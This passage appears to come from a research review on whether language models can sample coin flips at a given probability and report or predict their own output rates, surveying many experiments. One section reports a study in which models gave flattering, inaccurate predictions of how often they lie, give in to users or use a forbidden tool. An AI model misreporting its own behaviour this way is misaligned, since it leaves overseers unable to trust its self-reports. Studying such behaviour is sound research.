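A third task required the models to use the map. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Some of the four models did fairly well with words on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt listed the position of every word, so the rule itself wasn't the problem.

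A model could therefore identify a 4-by-4 grid without having information about where the words were, much as a person can know that a coin favours heads without knowing by how much. The description test required so little detail that it could not show whether the model had the information needed for the third task.

Smaller open models had a different problem. They did poorly on the third task even though their internal vectors came to reflect the layout of the map. They predicted the next word reliably when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled even with that when the walk was in the user's message. A coin experiment should therefore measure q and s with the flips in the same part of the conversation. Otherwise, a difference in format could be mistaken for a failure of self-description.

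### Rules that people learn without noticing

Psychologists have long studied the difference between following a pattern and being able to state it. In 1967, Arthur Reber's experiments showed that people could learn the patterns in an artificial grammar without being aware of them. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) adapted three later experiments from this tradition for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

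The first experiment is the closest to a coin flip. The models read short stories containing nine invented nouns, some with plurals ending in "-ka" and the others with irregular endings. They then chose plurals for six new nouns and explained how they had decided. Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times in each of two conditions.

| | Five regular nouns, four irregular | Three regular nouns, six irregular |
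|---|---|---|
| Share of "-ka" among plurals in the stories | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini: share of "-ka" in its answers | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini: runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o: share of "-ka" in its answers | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o: runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On average, o3-mini used "-ka" almost exactly as often as the stories did, but some runs used it nearly every time and others hardly ever. A typical run did not have a q of about 0.76. In the second condition, at least, runs that named the ending in their explanations also tended to use it more.

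GPT-4o looks more like Reber's subjects, since it used "-ka" for 42% of the new nouns in the first condition but never identified it as the regular ending. In some runs it did say that a regular pattern existed, and in a few of those it listed both "-ka" and "-po" as regular. But the researchers ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, so its 42% isn't a sampling rate in the sense of q either. They also asked for the rule rather than a percentage, so the experiment has no value for s.

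In the second experiment, the models judged whether sentences in an invented language were correct. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, including the correct ones. When asked how it had decided, it often explained that it had accepted only sentences that matched the examples. This explanation fits its behaviour well and describes its own procedure rather than the language. But the conversation contained all its earlier answers, so o3-mini could have inferred the procedure by reading them, as an outsider could.

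The third experiment used grammars that generate strings of letters, as Reber's did. Both models learned to tell correct strings from incorrect ones as they received feedback, and both learned the simpler grammar better. They also more accurately answered questions about the simpler grammar, such as which letters usually come first.

The comparison with people is limited because a person who has finished the learning phase must answer from memory, while a model can still process every example when it answers. A model that describes the grammar correctly may therefore have worked it out only when asked, and a failure may mean that it missed a pattern in examples still in its prompt. Fine-tuning a model and then questioning it without examples is closer to the human experiment.

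### Separating counting from self-report

To tell whether a model is counting heads or reporting q, an experimenter needs prompts in which q differs from the share of heads. Reordering the flips is a simple way to create them, because the models tend to give less weight to early flips. Suppose one block of 48 flips has 36 heads and another has 12. The prompt contains 48 heads in 96 flips whichever block comes first. If a model discounts early flips as quickly as Mistral-7B-Instruct did, q averaged over shuffles within each block should be about 0.25 when the block with 36 heads comes first and about 0.75 when it comes second.

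The experimenter would first measure q for each prompt, then ask the model to state the share of heads in the list, the coin's chance of heads, and how often the model itself would continue with heads. Each question would go in a separate copy of the prompt, and the model should answer without written reasoning.

If the last answer stays at 0.5 in both orders, the model is counting. If it moves from 0.25 to 0.75, the model might be reporting q, or it might be making a rough count that gives recent flips more weight. To separate these two explanations, the experimenter could fine-tune a copy of the model to triple its odds of printing heads, then show it the same flips. When most of the heads come late, its odds would rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and q from 0.75 to 0.90.

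| What the answer follows | Heads mostly early | Heads mostly late | Heads mostly late, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the flips in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The recent flips in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The model's own flip rate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The fine-tuning might also teach the model that coins in general favour heads. The question about the coin tests for this. If the answers about the coin and about the model's own flips both rise after fine-tuning, the model may have learned this. If only the answer about its own flips rises, the flips in the prompt can't explain the change, because they are the same before and after fine-tuning.

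## Models told the probability and asked to flip

A prompt such as "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" gives the model p, and the experiments test whether q, the model's own probability of printing heads, matches p. Chat models often fail this test. This is the opposite of the failure in the mixture and rule experiments, where models produced the right outputs but couldn't describe the process behind them.

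In 2023, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin found that models asked for uniformly random numbers returned some far more often than others, an early example of this gap between knowing a distribution and sampling from it. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that models simulating human decisions understood probabilities but sampled from them poorly, and that coding tools helped only partly.

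### Judging flips and producing them

Xiao and colleagues compared the two abilities in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024. They used a Python program to generate 100 flips for each of 11 coins, with chances of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The flips were ones and zeros, with one standing for heads here. They showed the model a set of flips and asked whether it came from a coin with a particular bias. Pairing each of the 11 sets with each of the 11 biases gives 121 questions, and the right answer is "yes" only for the 11 that pair a set with the bias of its own coin.

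The model reliably rejected wrong biases but made a few mistakes on the matching pairs. Even an ideal judge would make some mistakes there. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by more than 5 about 27% of the time, which puts it closer to a neighbouring bias. The matching pairs are still the important ones, because a model that always answered "no" would get the other 110 questions right.

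The researchers then told the model each bias, had it generate the flips itself, and asked the same questions about those flips. Accuracy on the matching pairs dropped sharply for every bias except 0 and 1. The scoring counted "no" as a mistake on these pairs, but "no" was often a reasonable answer because the flips didn't look like they came from the coin the model was supposed to imitate. The model also tended to attribute its flips to coins more likely to land heads than the one in the prompt, which suggests it had generated too many heads.

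This model could detect a skew in its own flips when given 100 of them in a prompt. But another model could reach the same conclusion from the same flips, so this isn't evidence that the model has special knowledge of q.

### The same coin in four wordings

For a finer measurement, Xiao and colleagues used 101 values of p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and asked for 100 flips at each value, one flip per call. If f is the share of heads at a given p, the total error is

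E = Σ |f − p|,

summed over the 101 values. Plotted against p, a perfect set of shares would lie on the diagonal, and E adds up the distances from it.

For comparison, a true random sampler would get an E of about 3, because 100 flips rarely match p exactly. A model that ignored the prompt and always flipped a fair coin would get about 25.5, and one that always chose the more likely side would get about 25.

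When the prompt gave only the probability of heads, Llama's E was 25.36, so on average it did no better than a model that ignored p. Rewording the prompt to give both probabilities was enough to lower E to 12.50 in one order and 16.59 in the other.

No wording worked best for every model. DeepSeek-V3 did better when the prompt gave only the probability of heads (17.76) than when it gave the probabilities of both heads and tails (20.78 and 23.26). OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano scored 30.23 when the prompt gave only the probability of tails, which is worse than flipping a fair coin every time. Asking for up to 500 words of analysis before each flip helped Llama slightly but had no consistent effect on GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen-2.5.

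All four wordings describe the same coin, so a model that copies p from the prompt will state the same value each time, even though q changes with the wording.

### Letting a computer propose the flip

Rejection sampling is a standard way to get samples from one distribution by filtering samples from another. Xiao and colleagues put it into words so that a language model could do the filtering, and called the result verbalised rejection sampling. It works as follows:

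1. A computer program flips a coin with a known chance r of heads. The researchers always used r = 0.5.
2. A prompt gives the model the target probability p, the value of r and the result of the flip.
3. The model accepts or rejects the flip. After a rejection, the program flips again.

The model should accept heads and tails with probabilities

A(heads) = p/(Mr) and A(tails) = (1 − p)/(M(1 − r)),

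where M is the larger of p/r and (1 − p)/(1 − r). Dividing by M keeps both probabilities at or below 1.

Suppose p = 0.75 and r = 0.5. Then p/r is 1.5 and (1 − p)/(1 − r) is 0.5, so M = 1.5. The model should accept heads with probability 0.75/(1.5 × 0.5) = 1 and tails with probability 0.25/(1.5 × 0.5) = 1/3. Of 600 proposed flips, about 300 are heads, and the model accepts all of them. About 300 are tails, and it accepts about 100 of them. Heads then make up about 300 of the 400 accepted flips, or 75%.

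The method reduced the error in all four models. These are averages over the four wordings:

| Model | E when flipping directly | E with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.81 | 6.08 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.00 | 11.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.30 | 6.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 20.27 | 5.47 |

This is surprising, because accepting a tail one time in three is itself a biased coin flip, and these models are bad at those. In one response for p = 0.75, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept a tail with probability 1/3, noted that it had no random number generator, and rejected the tail because 1/3 is less than 0.5. If it did this every time, every accepted flip would be heads.

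Part of the explanation is that the procedure shrinks the model's errors. Take a coin that favours heads, and suppose the model always accepts heads, as it should, but its probability of accepting tails is off by e. If f is now the share of heads among the accepted flips, then

|f − p| = p × f × |e|.

If a model flips directly with an error of e, its probability of heads is off by e. If it instead accepts half of the tails when p = 0.75, rather than the correct third, e is 0.167, but heads still make up 66.7% of accepted flips, which is only 0.083 below p.

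The computer also supplies some of the randomness. For a fair coin, the model should accept every flip, so the accepted flips are the computer's. The results depend more on the model's choices the further p is from one half.

To see how much the prompt itself contributed, the researchers removed the computer's randomness by always proposing heads. They chose values of p so that the correct chance of accepting ran from 0 to 1, and counted how often Llama accepted. E was 11.86, compared with 19.81 for direct flips. In its written explanations, Llama often left out M. When the researchers told it to include M, it calculated the acceptance probability correctly but sampled less accurately, and E rose to 18.45.

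GPT-4.1-nano's results suggest that the improvement comes from the algorithm rather than the prompt. Its accept-or-reject decisions alone had an error (E) of 26.68, worse than its direct flips, but the full procedure reduced its error to 11.00.

### What a supplied random number changes

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence about which part of sampling goes wrong. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models for 1,024 independent draws from distributions such as a bell curve or the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability. Their main experiments didn't include a coin.

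They used fit tests, which calculate how likely a true random sample is to differ from the target at least as much as the model's draws did. Every model failed on all three main targets. Even the best result, from Gemini 3.0 Pro, had a probability below 10⁻⁴¹. These tests can detect small errors (for a fair coin, 1,024 flips are enough to detect an error of about 0.03), so failing one doesn't prove that the draws are badly off, but these were. Two digits made up about 82% of Qwen3-8B's draws instead of 20%.

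The order of the options also affected the draws. With the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the draws favoured "up". With "up" and "down" moved to the front, the draws favoured "left" and "right".

Raising the temperature helped only a little. Going from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's two most frequent digits from about 82% to 68%. Even at 10, the draws still failed the tests, and many answers became unreadable. Turning off written reasoning made Qwen3 do worse: it answered 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. The reasoning had added some variety, since each written step gave the sampling function another chance to lead to a different answer.

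The researchers then put a random number between 0 and 1, generated by Python, in each prompt. In one example, the number was 0.639 and the options were seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7, rounded the result down to 4, and chose the colour at position 4, counting from 0. With this help, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the bell-curve test. The method also worked for unequal probabilities. When the targets for four directions were 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, Qwen3-32B chose them 18%, 40%, 31% and 11% of the time.

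A related experiment used a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a random-looking result. The prompt contained the code and a different seed each time, and the model had to work through the arithmetic without running anything. With a seed of 1, for example, the code computes

1,103,515,245 × 1 + 12,345 = 1,103,527,590,

and takes the last digit, 0, as the draw. Qwen3-8B got 97.5% of these digits right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. But when the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain seeds and the draws became skewed again.

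The two versions of this experiment differ only in where the seed comes from. The models could read the target distribution and turn a random number into a draw, so they failed at making the random choice itself. Having a model pick the seed doesn't avoid this problem, because that also requires logits that spread probability over many tokens.

When the prompt supplies a random number, each flip has one right answer, so post-training that favours a single best answer doesn't hurt performance. If p = 0.7 and the rule is to print heads when the number is below 0.7, then 0.64 gives heads and 0.85 gives tails. The model's q should be near 1 for 0.64 and near 0 for 0.85, and heads comes up 70% of the time only across many prompts.

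Gemini models produced skewed digits even when they could run Python code to generate random numbers, possibly because the environment started from the same seed on every run. Telling them to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction.

### One list or a thousand separate calls

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, including a coin with p = 0.7. They asked for 1,000 draws in a single reply, and separately for one draw in each of 1,000 independent calls. In the single reply, the best model, GPT-4o, passed the fit tests for 40% of the distributions, and the median model passed for 7%. With independent calls, the only pass among the 165 combinations of model and distribution was Llama-4-Scout on the coin.

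For the coin, each number is the model's error, measured as the difference between its share of heads and the share in a computer-generated sample.

| Model | 1,000 flips in one reply | 1,000 separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | under 0.01 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.06 | 0.32 |
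| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Five models had an error of 0.32 with separate calls, probably because they answered heads every time. That would give an error of 0.30 against exactly 70% heads, so the computer's sample presumably had about 68%. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced GPT-4o's error to 0.21 but left Gemma's at 0.32.

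As in the earlier list experiments, a model can correct for its previous flips, so an accurate list is weak evidence about q on a single flip. Gu and colleagues at DeepMind found direct evidence for this when they requested many lists and saw that the first or second values alone didn't follow the target distribution. At those positions the model has at most one earlier draw to correct for, so its task is nearly as hard as in a separate call. Longer lists aren't necessarily better. Zhao and colleagues tested two models at several list lengths, and both drifted further from the target beyond 1,000 draws.

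Llama-4-Scout's success on the coin did not carry over to two other tasks. When the researchers asked it to write descriptions of people for an image generator and make 50.5% of them women, 97.2% of its descriptions were of women. When told to spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions evenly across positions, it put them in B 42.3% of the time and in D 6.4%. The model's q matched p for one coin and one wording, which does not show a general ability to sample at a stated rate.

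Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have no working internal sampler, and the evidence supports this fairly well for independent draws. They also suggest that if a model needs outside tools even for simple distributions, it has learned to talk about randomness without the underlying competence. This goes too far given the DeepMind results, because a model that converts a supplied number into the right draw can use the distribution as well as talk about it.

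### Odds that change with the order of the words

All these experiments count outputs, so their results combine errors in the model's probabilities with sampling noise. Lovering and colleagues avoided the noise by reading the token probabilities directly. They prompted the model with unfinished stories, like the marble example described earlier, instead of asking for a flip. If the bag holds 17 red and 99 blue marbles, the model's probabilities for "red" and "blue" should be 15% and 85%.

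Across 12 models and about 165,000 versions of the marble problem, one study compared the models' probabilities with a few simple patterns, such as always choosing the more common colour or always choosing the first one mentioned. GPT-4o-mini often put its probability on the first option regardless of the numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B often put its probability on the second. The colour names also had an effect. For example, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first colour when the second was white.

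These patterns help answer the objection that a model may be predicting the likelier outcome instead of simulating a draw, because choosing the first colour in the sentence isn't a sensible way to do either.

Chat training raised the total probability of the two colours in Google's Gemma-2-9B from 0.39 in the base version to 0.99 in the chat version, so the chat model almost always named a colour from the story. But chat training generally also concentrated too much of that probability on one option, the mode collapse described earlier.

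### Whether the models can report their own skew

Together with the fine-tuning experiments, these results show that a model can describe a probability but fail to sample at it, or the reverse. Stating a coin's bias is better evidence of self-description when the model learned the bias through fine-tuning, because no document stated it, whereas a model that reads "70%" and repeats it has only copied it.

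Suppose a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but it outputs heads on every call. If it then gives the probability of heads as 70%, that answer matches the coin described in the prompt but is 30 percentage points below the model's own rate of heads. To describe its own flips correctly, the model would have to answer 100%, despite the 70% in its prompt.

The models' written explanations offer a little evidence that they don't accurately describe how they produce their answers. Xiao and colleagues include examples of Llama's reasoning when p was 0.75. In one, the model proposed to flip a fair coin three times and print 0 only if all three landed heads, which would give 1 with probability 7/8 instead of 3/4. It then made up three flips and printed 1. In another, it divided the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.75 and described drawing a random number, but it deliberately chose one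 from the larger part.

Llama's remark that it had no random number generator looks more like self-knowledge, but the prompt had told it exactly that.

The main experiments by Xiao, the DeepMind team and Zhao never asked a model how often it would itself print heads. An experimenter could easily add the question "If 100 separate copies of you received this prompt, how many would answer heads?" and compare the answer with the measured q. A correct answer on one prompt would prove little, because the training data may well include papers about language models that favour heads or the number 7, and the model could be repeating what it had read.

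Wording effects make a better test possible. Suppose a story contains equal numbers of red and blue marbles, and the experimenter swaps the order of the colours. The true probability stays at 50%, but q should move in opposite directions for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, because one tends to choose the first option and the other the second. If both models answer 50%, they are probably restating the odds in the story. If both predict a preference for the first colour, they may be repeating a general belief about language models. There would be good reason to think that each model's answers depend on its own q only if each predicted its own preference on many word pairs and in both orders.

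## Models asked to predict their own outputs

The coin experiments mostly asked models about p, the coin's chance of heads. A model asked about q, its own rate of heads, may answer correctly by using general knowledge about chat models or flips printed earlier in the conversation. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

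### Comparing a model with other models

The usual test compares a model's predictions of its own outputs with another model's predictions of them. Suppose model A outputs heads 95% of the time for a certain prompt and predicts 90%. If model B sees the same prompt and predicts 70% for A, then A has predicted itself better than B has. If B also predicts 90%, general knowledge about chat models could explain both predictions.

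If model A predicts its own outputs better than model B does, the reason may be that B lacks information, for instance because it has never seen A's outputs. If A predicts every model better than B does, including B, then the result shows only that A is a good forecaster. A full version of the test has every model predict itself and every other model, and checks for an advantage that appears only when a model predicts itself.

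The first major use of this test was *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses and compared them with other models trained to predict the same responses. The models predicted their own responses more accurately than the other models did, which Binder and colleagues interpreted as evidence of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar object that a model trained to predict another model's responses learns from a finite set of examples, so it may be less accurate because it has seen too few.

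*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that large differences between models make such results hard to interpret. Its own experiments compare the scores a model assigns directly to pieces of language with the answers it gives when asked about them. If a model had access to its own scores, its answers should match them better than they match another model's scores, but the experiments did not find this.

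### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

Naphade and colleagues ran a cross-model test on models that they had not fine-tuned to predict themselves. One of their tasks resembles a coin because it offers two options. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas, for example about whether to report a friend, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed enough about the choice. For each dilemma, they collected three probabilities for option A:

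- t, the target: the probability the model wrote down after reasoning step by step, averaged over ten runs.
- s, the prediction: the probability the model expected to write down after reasoning, given without any reasoning and averaged over ten runs.
- g, the gut answer: the probability the model gave when it decided directly, also without reasoning.

They measured the distance between two such probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two options is

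D(t, s) = t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)).

The divergence is zero when s equals t and grows as they move apart. If a model answers t = 0.8 after reasoning, a prediction of s = 0.7 gives a divergence of 0.026, and a gut answer of s = 0.5 gives 0.193. On average, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned answers than its gut answers were.

However, this experiment compares one stated probability with another. Its target, t, is the average of the probabilities that the model wrote down. It isn't q, because it doesn't count how often the model chose option A. A model that writes "0.8" after all ten runs has t = 0.8, even if it then always acts on the likelier option and so chooses A every time.

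Asking for a prediction may also just make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-32B. The request spread the model's attention more evenly over the prompt in one late layer, and copying that attention pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the answer. They suggest that the wider attention allows a broader analysis of the dilemma. A broader analysis would bring the answer closer to the reasoned one even if the model had no information about itself.

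The cross-model comparison partly addresses this objection, since other models could also consider the dilemma carefully. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a result at least this strong would turn up about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But this result pools the dilemmas with three other tasks, so it doesn't show that models predict themselves better on the dilemmas alone. In the other tasks, models predicted a particular word of their own answer, identified which wording of a question had produced a response, and wrote clues from which a fresh copy had to guess a secret word. Naphade and colleagues also don't describe giving the other models any record of the target's behaviour, which makes those models a weaker comparison than the imitators in *Looking Inward*.

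A self-advantage on the word task has a simple explanation. A model asked for the first word of its answer can start computing the answer and report the word it gets, while another model doing the same would often get a different word. This counts as privileged access because an outsider can't run the first model's network, but it doesn't require the model to represent any fact about itself. For a coin, the same shortcut gives the model one flip rather than the rate q.

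None of the four tasks requires a model to describe the computation behind an output. Naphade and colleagues consider that ability very limited, even in large models.

### Naming a trained first word

Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues is closer to the fine-tuning tests on coins. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 general questions to use words from a random list of 50 as the first or second word of its replies. They then asked it questions of a kind not included in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model named its trained words more accurately than it had before fine-tuning.

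As with the coins, the training data contained only outputs and no statements about them. Naphade and colleagues think the result may explain how models learn to introspect without being trained to.

However, an association between a question and a word would be enough to produce this result. Suppose training taught the model to begin its reply to a question about bread with "copper", perhaps by raising the score of "copper" whenever that question appears in the text. A prompt that repeats the question and then asks for the model's first word would then also raise that score, whether or not the network processed the words "my first word" correctly. The researchers also let the model output only the 50 trained words during the test, so even a small increase could decide the answer.

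An equivalent test for a coin would be to ask a fine-tuned model which side it will print for KLS. A higher score for "H" would produce the right answer without any information about a rate. The reflection questions in *Connecting the Dots* avoid this problem because they ask for a number. For a stricter test of the words, the experimenter could ask how many letters the first word will have, or whether it names a metal. The experimenter could also ask which word a different model would use. If Qwen3-8B still answered "copper", its answer wouldn't be about itself.

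Even a stricter test of this kind wouldn't measure whether the model can state a probability, because the score counts only correct words. To test that, the experimenter could train the model to begin with "copper" 70% of the time and "silver" 30% of the time, then ask it for the percentages.

### Inferring the temperature from the text

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a weaker definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. Under this definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. The paper applied the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

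In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe their writing, so this wasn't introspection.

The other example was the model's sampling temperature. At a low setting of 0.5, Gemini estimated that its temperature was relatively low, because its responses had been consistent and focused. At 1.5, the same prompt produced an erratic reply in which the model denied having a temperature parameter. The correct answer at 0.5 is weak evidence on its own, since a model that always said "low" would also have got it right. But Comșa and Shanahan's argument is about what such an answer would mean if it really depended on the temperature:

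1. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the report.
2. The temperature is an internal state of the model.
3. The temperature affects the text that the model writes, and the model can correctly infer the temperature from that text.
4. Therefore, the model's report of its temperature can be introspective.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reject premise 1 in their reply, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They think introspection must give a model information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it with the same amount of computation or less. Inferring the temperature from text doesn't need privileged access, because another model can read the same text. In their own temperature experiments, they found that models can appear to meet the weaker definition of introspection while failing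 this stronger one.

The case for premise 1 comes from philosophy. Comșa and Shanahan cite accounts in which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, for instance by interpreting their own behaviour. If that is right, requiring privileged access might rule out much of human introspection. The opposing argument is that without this requirement, a model that reads its own output is doing nothing special. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts a stricter rule that the causal path from the state to the report must stay inside the network. It explicitly excludes inferring an abnormal internal state from earlier outputs.

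Premise 2 depends on what counts as part of the model. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" broadly for processes hidden from the user, which includes the temperature. Simmons defines a language model to include its sampling function, so the temperature is part of the model. But the temperature isn't a state of the network, which computes the same logits for the first word of a reply at any temperature. The temperature can affect the network only through words already sampled.

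Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a model could in principle infer the temperature from its own text better than an outsider could. Suppose a model prints heads 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, and so about 94% of the time at 0.5. Someone who sees 94 heads in 100 flips can't tell whether this is an 80% model at 0.5 or a 94% model at 1. The model could tell them apart if it could also use its own q at a temperature of 1. So a model can have privileged access and still need to read its own text. The cross-model test can detect this combination, because both models read the same flips and the one that produced them should estimate the temperature more accurately if it uses privileged access.

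The dispute is mostly about the word "introspection", but the choice of definition affects what would count as success when a model reports the bias of its own coin flips. A model that prints 100 flips, counts 93 heads and says "93%" would meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because it has described its own behaviour accurately and its flip rate caused the answer. But the answer gives users no information they couldn't get by counting the flips themselves.

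### Descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict how often they do things such as lie under pressure, use a forbidden tool, or abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. Between June and August 2026, they ran nine evaluations on twelve model settings: six small and mid-size models, and three frontier models with and without written reasoning.

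Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the school subjects in a test of general knowledge, and each condition has a measured rate. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it rewards a model for knowing where it misbehaves more and where it misbehaves less. These are the average scores:

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
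|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Including the exact questions in the prompt helped, but asking about the model itself didn't. With the questions included, the difference between the self and general versions was −0.03 (95% CI −0.10 to +0.03), so any real advantage for self-prediction is probably small.

The last column overstates the case against self-knowledge, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. Comparing single answers is fairer. With the exact questions, a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This is roughly what we'd expect if the models were describing AI assistants in general.

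Showing a model its own record gave it no special advantage either. When models saw their own measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest, their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28.

A failure to predict oneself means little if all models behave alike, since there is then almost nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's rates was its own, using

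1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The estimate was only 4% for accuracy on general knowledge, but about 97% for whether an airline booking agent breaks company policy. The models did no better where there was more to know: their self-predictions for the booking agent scored 0.11 even with the task in front of them. That score comes from only seven conditions, however, and the models saw only the beginning of each conversation.

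Asking a model about itself did consistently make its answers more flattering. Compared with predictions about AI agents in general, predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower for six evaluations where a high rate is bad, and 7 points higher for accuracy, where a high rate is good. In one evaluation of dangerous tool use, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool in any condition, so the answers gave no information about which situations are riskier.

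Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models'. The difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test data, which makes the negative results more credible. The final data also did not confirm the models' apparent self-advantage in the preliminary data, which fell from 0.21 to −0.11 on dangerous tool use and from 0.17 to 0.03 on general knowledge. Naphade and colleagues' pooled p of 0.021 has not yet had a comparable check.

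The two studies tested different kinds of prediction, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A network can compute the next word of an answer from a single prompt by beginning to answer it. But how often a model gives in to disagreement depends on many conversations, and no single run of the network needs to represent that rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why fine-tuning models on their own records produces only narrow gains.

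A side experiment of theirs fits this explanation. Models saw the exact general-knowledge questions and predicted the accuracy of another model, which the prompt named. The predictions correlated at 0.21 with the named model's results and at 0.28 with the predicting model's own. Reading the questions apparently led the predicting model to work on them itself, and its own performance then affected its prediction.

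The coin's q for one fixed prompt is easier to predict, because it follows directly from the heads and tails logits that the network computes in a single run on that prompt. The average of q over 15 prompt formats is more like the rates in *Strangers to Themselves*. An experimenter should ask about both, because a model that can predict its flip rate for the prompt it is reading may still be unable to say how often it generally prints heads for that coin.

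### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

All these tests rely on a single number written by the model, which can leave out much of the available information. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this problem in *Don't Ask*, using ratings of internal states. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

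They compared the ratings with probes, which measured how far the network's internal vectors pointed in a certain direction. To find the direction for happiness, for example, they had each model answer neutral questions under instructions that made it sound happy or sad, and compared the resulting vectors. The probes measure a model's internal state without relying on its answers, though they don't show that it feels anything.

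Martorell and Bianchi calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Li and colleagues used a similar method for flips shown in a prompt.

Suppose one answer has a 55% chance of being 5 and a 45% chance of being 6, while another has a 55% chance of being 5 and a 45% chance of being 4. The most probable digit is 5 in both cases, but the averages are 5.45 and 4.55. Sampling one digit from each would sometimes reveal a difference, but it would also add noise that the average avoids.

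Across 32,000 answers, the average digit generally had the strongest correlation with the probe:

| Rated state | Most probable digit | Sampled digit | Average digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The same method, averaging the possible answers weighted by their probabilities, suits questions about a model's own flip rate. A model might always write "80%" for two coins but give "90%" a higher probability for one of them, and the average can reveal that difference. However, the experimenter calculates this average, and it may not match any answer the model would write. A model that puts half its probability on 2 and half on 8, for example, has an average rating of 5 but would never write 5. To find out whether a model can state its bias to a user, we also need the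 answers it prints.

The correlations in the table also come from probe readings taken after the model had read the rating question. Martorell and Bianchi found that the question changed the probed state, and that the ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Steering the network along the probe directions changed the ratings, so they depended to some extent on the internal vectors. But the rating of one state was as strongly related to the probes for other states as to its own, and the ratings changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. In larger models, the ratings were no more strongly related to the earlier state and were no better at distinguishing between states.

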